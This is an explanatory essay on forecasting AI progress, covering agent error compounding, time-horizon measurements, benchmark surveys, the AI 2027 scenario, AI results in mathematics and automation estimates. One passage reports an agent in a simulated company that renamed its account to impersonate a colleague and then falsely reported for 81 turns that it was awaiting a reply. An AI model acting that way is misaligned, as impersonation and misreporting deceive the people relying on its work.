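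In more realistic work, errors also come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,518 runs by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The tasks came from software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one had been wrong. Part of that ratio must come from hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout, but the experiment with altered histories suggests that earlier errors also cause some of the later ones.

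*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The researchers then had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of other systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. All these runs had failed, so the figures don't measure how often agents notice their mistakes in time.

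### Recovery and error correction

In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, an agent's runs are much more likely to survive 100 steps if it can fix its errors. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive without recovery, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance of fixing its error at each step. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases.

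Whether agents recover from mistakes seems to depend largely on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed the errors, for example through a failed test. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when the program rejected an action, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when nothing prompted them, for example when they had to remember a detail from instructions read much earlier.

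Developers can also add error correction from outside the model. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find the first mistake in a run. Using it to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a benchmark of software repairs.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes just over a million moves. Language models working alone go wrong after a few hundred moves at most. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only the current position, and sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by m votes. If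 the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, it wins with probability

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the system has roughly a one in three chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The system did complete the puzzle without an error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models.

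A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues chose it only as a test of reliability. The method needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps, each with an answer that copies of the model can produce consistently enough for a vote. Large parts of data processing have steps of this kind, but a legal brief or a research plan has few. Voting also fails if the copies make the same mistake.

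### Whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on

If an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted METR's early results reasonably well. The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

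In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every AI system's success rate fell quickly over short tasks and more slowly over long ones. If this pattern holds, AI systems would do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

Ord's new reading is also uncertain, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 1,000 minutes. Average success falls to 47% for tasks of 100 minutes, but only to 44% for tasks of 200 minutes. The risk of failure seems to decline as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task.

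Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's data. In the first version of the data, the results for five leading models suggested, if anything, that the risk rises during a task. In the second version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

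This uncertainty is serious for uses that need very high reliability. According to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Someone who knows that a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't know, even roughly, which tasks it can do 99 times out of 100.

### Predicting task scores from loss or smaller models

Since 2024 researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks as reliably as scaling laws predict loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found where prediction fails for multiple-choice tests. They checked how closely results on each question followed training compute across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

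On a benchmark of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that models gave the right answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Scoring next compares this probability with those of the other options, and after that step the share of questions with such a close correlation fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link further. For example, a small model might give the right option a 20% probability and the best wrong option 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

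Simple formulas often fail to predict how task performance changes with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale.

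Training data is one reason for the inconsistency. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute but on different text can have different task scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the mix of data is fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities across many tasks, even if their size or design differs. A laboratory that trains small and large models on the same mix can therefore predict more than an outsider comparing models from different companies. But the curve that connects loss to a given ability isn't always predictable, so knowing the next model's loss may not be enough to predict its abilities if no model has reached that loss before.

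More flexible methods forecast better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models and tasks that it hadn't seen in training. But a low average error doesn't rule out the large misses that surprise people, since a miss of 40 percentage points on one of the 66 tasks adds only 0.6 points to the average.

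Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that averaging over many benchmarks also gives clearer trends. A model's general level is therefore the easiest thing to forecast, but companies and workers usually want to know about one particular task. All of these methods also assume that the next model will be trained in a similar way to the models in the data.

### Reasoning models

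That assumption failed from late 2024. Developers make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model writes many attempts at a mathematical problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. For software, the program can check whether the code passes its tests. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from won and lost games in much the same way.

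Developers no longer need a person to write out a good solution for the model to imitate, but the model must sometimes succeed on its own. If 2% of its attempts are right, a batch of 64 has a 73% chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If 0.01% are right, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. This is probably one reason the method became productive only after ordinary training had produced fairly capable models.

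The second change is more computation per answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it produces the next word. It can get round this limit by writing down intermediate results and using them as input for later steps. Minerva already wrote out its solutions in 2022, but reinforcement learning rewards models for written steps that lead to correct answers, including any checking or changes of approach that help.

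Sinha and colleagues measured the effect with their adding task, this time giving all the words at once and asking only for the total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't reliably add even four numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, could add more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, added 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of its steps right. Running several attempts in parallel and taking the most common answer helped only slightly, so the benefit came from working longer. Adding numbers is a narrow test, and the researchers consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks.

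Forecasts based on pretraining compute and loss included neither change. Bengio and colleagues write that letting models compute for longer brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. They add that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors during longer tasks.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A trend in measured ability should cope better with new methods than a forecast from loss, because any long trend already includes some past inventions. Epoch AI tested in April 2026 whether progress had stayed on such a trend. It used four measures:

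- its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

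On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the test shows that progress sped up but not exactly how fast. It also doesn't show why, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer working time and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months.

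The test also doesn't show how long the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. It attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. If this training grows from 1% to half of a company's training compute, it has grown 50-fold, and it can't grow 50-fold again unless total training compute becomes much larger. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR still measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

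WeirdML was the exception in Epoch AI's test. A single straight line predicted progress on it best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The test also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

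The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their efforts and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. No program can check whether a business strategy was wise, for example, so companies can't train models on strategy the way they train them on programming and mathematics.

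## 2025 to 2026: better forecasts, then new surprises in software and mathematics

By the end of 2024, forecasters could extrapolate from several years of benchmark results and learn from many recent misses. One large group got most of its benchmark forecasts for 2025 about right but was badly wrong about how much money AI companies would make. In 2026, AI advanced faster in software, and especially in mathematics, than people who followed these areas closely had expected.

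### The AI Digest survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress, opened a survey about where things would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the project's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while published researchers surveyed in December 2024 with the same definition gave 2042. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

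So these were mostly young AI professionals who expected very fast progress. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
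| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The match between the forecasts and the result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the final figure comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums.

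OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 shortly after the survey opened, which made FrontierMath much easier to forecast. People who answered before the announcement had to foresee a rise of almost 39 points, while those who answered afterward had to foresee only about 17. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third out of the 421 respondents, answered a week before the announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she didn't overestimate progress.

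Respondents' written reasons suggest two causes for the miss on Cybench. Some said the tasks looked hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since being good at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training for this kind of task and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the test, and the many models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved 87% of the problems.

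Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast slightly better than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Expecting human-level AI soon therefore doesn't seem to explain the good forecasts. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive if they disagree about how much the scores mean.

### AI companies' revenue

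AI Digest also asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is their December revenue multiplied by 12. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this error came from the survey itself, which gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, using a four-month-old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $22 billion, so the outdated number explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from growth that people didn't expect, since many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple and it rose 4.8-fold.

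Some may also have misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole of 2025. Cotra did, and the year's total was very close to her forecast of $17 billion. But she thinks she multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, which would have given the same number whichever way she read the question.

These respondents overestimated AI's progress on tests and underestimated its revenue, contrary to the common view that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly in usefulness. However, they were exceptionally optimistic about tests to begin with, and revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Revenue may have beaten their forecasts because many uses were close to breaking even, so a modest improvement was enough to make many firms start buying.

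Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had reasonably argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new threat, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered a model that could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

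Cotra's median forecast for annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, which would be another 3.6-fold rise. The forecast included a 20% chance that revenue would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion.

### Cotra's forecasts for software

In the same set of January 2026 forecasts, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

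Her future colleagues at METR had similar expectations. In an informal staff poll, respondents gave, on average, a 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of passing 32 hours. Only ten to twelve people answered each question.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, no longer believed her forecast. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it was hardly plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

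Cotra didn't put much weight on the 12-hour estimate, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's staff called the measurement extremely noisy. She relied more on the individual results. Of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although these projects have unusually exact specifications.

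On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. By that figure, the January forecast was nearly perfect and the March guess was almost four times too high, but the comparison isn't a fair test of either.

### Why the time horizons aren't comparable

The main difficulty is that the tasks change. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on its previous task set were unreliable, because too few tasks were long enough to separate strong models. A new set solves this problem but also changes the estimates for the same models. When METR last switched sets, in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The growth rate was more stable. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days both with the old estimates and with a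 series that replaced them with new ones where available.

If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in November should have reached about 68 hours, far more than the reported 27. The new tasks may be harder for AI systems than older tasks that take people the same time, or the estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high. The same growth from the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, gives 30 hours, so noise in that one measurement could account for nearly all of the gap.

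Cotra's two numbers also referred to different things. In January she forecast the figure METR would publish, whatever tasks it used, and she noted that measuring even 24 hours would require new tasks. In March she guessed at the true ability of AI agents on software tasks like those in the old set. METR's 27-hour figure covers only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

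In March, Cotra also described a deeper problem with measuring very long tasks. Two people can't usefully split the search for a single fault in a program, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A project that takes one person a month is easier to divide, and one that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most year-long software projects are a series of tasks that take a few weeks each, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make continuous progress on a project of any size, with some planning and the rest doing the individual tasks.

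Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Her colleague at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since adding people stops helping at some point. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a large team would need nearly as long as one person. For longer tasks, the two times could diverge quickly, and a horizon measured in individual time could rise sharply without an equally large change in what AI systems can do.

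### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, plus about 60 superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its organisers asked participants to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among the experts and 3.5 among the superforecasters, while a sample of the general public said 3.

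On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast, and it covered 84% of the rise the experts expected by the end of December.

The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave an AI system an even chance of doing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take ten months at the pace of 2019 to 2025 and five months at the pace METR measured in November. For the experts' date to be right, growth would have to slow to roughly one doubling every three years. That is possible, but METR's data up to then showed no sign of such a slowdown.

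The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, although they had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament. They had also changed their minds more since the previous summer. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

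Both groups still placed general AI decades away. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Some of the caution must come from the word "every", because falling short in a single occupation would delay the date.

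### The AI 2027 scenario

Progress was slower than some forecasts predicted. The best known of these is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI systems learn to do all of an AI company's programming in early 2027, research speeds up, and by the end of that year machines far surpass people in every field.

By the summer of 2025, readers could see that AI progress was behind the scenario's schedule. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was around 75%, when the scenario had it at 85% by about then. The scenario's accelerating curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026 and passed three hours only in May.

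In early 2026, the scenario's authors graded their own 2025 predictions. For each number they had forecast, they calculated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted speed, but this figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numbers concerned computing power. Counting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category, which the authors preferred, gives between 58% and 66%.

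Most of their descriptions were more accurate than their numbers. They had predicted that AI agents could order food or fill in spreadsheets but would struggle to find many users, and that coding agents would save programmers hours or sometimes days. But they overestimated the leading company's advantage. In the scenario it is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they put the real lead among American companies at two months at most.

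At 65% of the forecast speed, the predicted one-year progression from automated programming to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median date for fully automated programming was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had moved their dates later during 2025.

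According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo returned in November 2026 to his earlier forecast that AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November, for which four researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its internal index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI's help with research.

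This surprised even some people who study the question for a living. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has published many such forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, which had looked much too fast less than a year earlier.

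Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. Staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also estimates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably do more than 100-fold.

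Changing a forecast twice in two years isn't a fault in itself, since the evidence supported different conclusions at different times. But the first change had better evidence behind it. In early 2026 the authors could compare fifteen public numbers with their own predictions, while the case for moving back depends much more on one company's unpublished data.

In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over nearly all of the leading company's research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters told her this seemed high, but by March she thought it was about right again. She still thought this was much more likely to happen within three to five years, because AI systems seemed worse than people at judging which research to pursue.

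### Mathematics in 2026

At the start of 2026, AI systems were much better at contest problems than at research. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the previous summer's Olympiad results were a good baseline for what to expect of leading models, though he acknowledged that AI had solved or helped solve a few open problems. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto (2026) dates Litt's remarks to January and considers them out of date by May.

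Cotra had listed five tasks that she thought AI systems probably still wouldn't manage by the end of the year, and she expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She thought an AI system would likely solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, so she was right that research would be harder than contests but expected a longer gap between AI's success in the two.

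In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which a distance repeats more often than mathematicians had thought possible. A week later, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July an Anthropic model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that the result was verified by the day after it was announced.

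In September, an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

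On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 more problems. Several concerned the other Millennium problems but didn't settle them. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that kept getting thinner higher up, but OpenAI's model excluded them from a strip of constant width. Another paper showed how to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, though nobody has yet found a case where this saves time in practice.

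Only a few weeks later, in November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The first computer-checked version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Claude has since reduced it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

### How many problems, out of how many

OpenAI's agents solved around 9% of the about 4,000 problems it gave them, so the famous successes can give a misleading impression on their own. The company hasn't said which problems the agents failed on, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. But the solved problems include 90 of the 500 leading open problems on one ranking, by the count in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also used fairly little effort, with about three hours' worth of computing per solution and mostly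 the same prompt for every problem.

Few people had publicly predicted anything like this. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, later an active user of these systems, predicted that computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". He expected a short golden age before that, in which computers would do only the boring parts. He was right that computers would get better at proving theorems, but a range of a century was far too wide to help anyone plan.

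### What the Millennium forecasts measured

In 2025 the expert panel gave a median 20.4% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median among superforecasters was 20.5%. AI solved one in 2026 and another two months later, so these forecasts look much too low, although the question was stricter than it sounds.

The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because, under this rule, a proof would have had to appear before the end of 2025. He will almost certainly be scored as right, with a Brier score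 of 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

The rule also affects the forecasts for 2030. After the proof of the Poincaré conjecture appeared, the Clay Institute took seven years to declare its conditions met. If a panellist thought there was a 40% chance that AI would solve a problem in time, and a 50% chance that the institute would then act before the deadline, the right answer to the panel's question would be 20%, which was the median forecast. The published number doesn't show how much of the doubt was about AI and how much was about the institute.

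Mayland's own figure for 2030 was 40%. The biggest influence on it was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or publicity, and gave it more weight than most of the panel seem to have. Hassabis's estimate turned out to be only a few months early, though a rival company was the first to solve one of the problems.

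### Why proofs suit current training

Reasoning models learn from attempts that a program can check, and mathematics allows an unusually thorough check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a program checks that it follows from the steps and theorems before it. This catches lucky guesses and errors that cancel out, which a marker who sees only the final answer can miss. The check takes very little computing power, and a confident writing style doesn't affect the result.

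The same check also helps while a model is working, because it largely prevents the compounding of errors that ruins many long tasks. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance of a flawless proof is about 1 in 23,000. If a checker instead rejects each wrong step at once and the model gets three independent tries at each step, a step fails once in a million times and the whole proof succeeds 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this, and a valid step can still lead nowhere, so the model also has to find a workable plan.

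Automatic checking can also make a low success rate useful. A firm couldn't use an invoice system that failed 91% of the time, but a mathematician can ignore failures that a program rejects. So OpenAI's model was worth using on open problems well before it could solve most of them.

A proof assistant confirms only that a proof matches a formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that a computer could check. The other 245 need human readers, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from a group without such code. After the Navier–Stokes proof, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the leading prize in mathematics, objected in an open letter that solving problems to show off a model could close lines of research without producing new techniques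 or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

Software tests give a similar but weaker check, since code can pass them and still be badly designed or hard to maintain. Research judgement is much harder to check. For its November update, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its own researchers rated none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

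## 2013 to 2026: estimating and measuring which tasks AI can do

Few people prove theorems for a living, and an employer can't infer from AI's progress in mathematics which other tasks it can do. Economists have tried to estimate this since 2013, at first by asking experts to judge job descriptions. More recently, researchers have given AI systems realistic tasks and had people judge the results.

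### The 47% estimate

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that computers could probably take over. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled each of 70 occupations as automatable or not, depending on whether computers could do all its tasks if enough data were available.

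They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings of skills they expected to remain hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and 47% of workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

Frey and Osborne estimated what might become technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. They didn't predict how many employers would automate, but newspapers often reported their estimate as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

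Their method also treated everyone in an occupation alike, giving all bookkeeping clerks, for example, a 98% probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey of what individual workers do and found that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were highly automatable. This figure was much lower because they described jobs in more detail, not because they were more sceptical about the technology, since they started from Frey and Osborne's own probabilities.

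### Exposure to language models

Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked an easier question in *GPTs are GPTs*: could a language model at least halve the time a person takes to do a task, with no loss of quality? If so, they counted the task as exposed. GPT-4 and people familiar with language models each labelled the O*NET tasks.

With a chat window alone, about 15% of tasks were exposed. If developers also built software around the model, such as a tool that let it search a company's files, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. About 80% of workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

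The table compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the share of tasks that the human labellers in 2023 considered exposed, including tasks that needed extra software.

| Occupation | Probability of being automatable, 2013 | Tasks exposed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 99% | 100% |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | 100% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 100% |

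The columns measure different things. A language model could speed up every task in a job without being able to do any of them alone, and a robot might replace a dishwasher though a chatbot could not. Even so, the 2013 estimate now looks wrong for writers and mathematicians. Frey and Osborne had assumed that originality would protect an occupation from automation, and their model applied that assumption to hundreds of occupations that nobody had checked individually.

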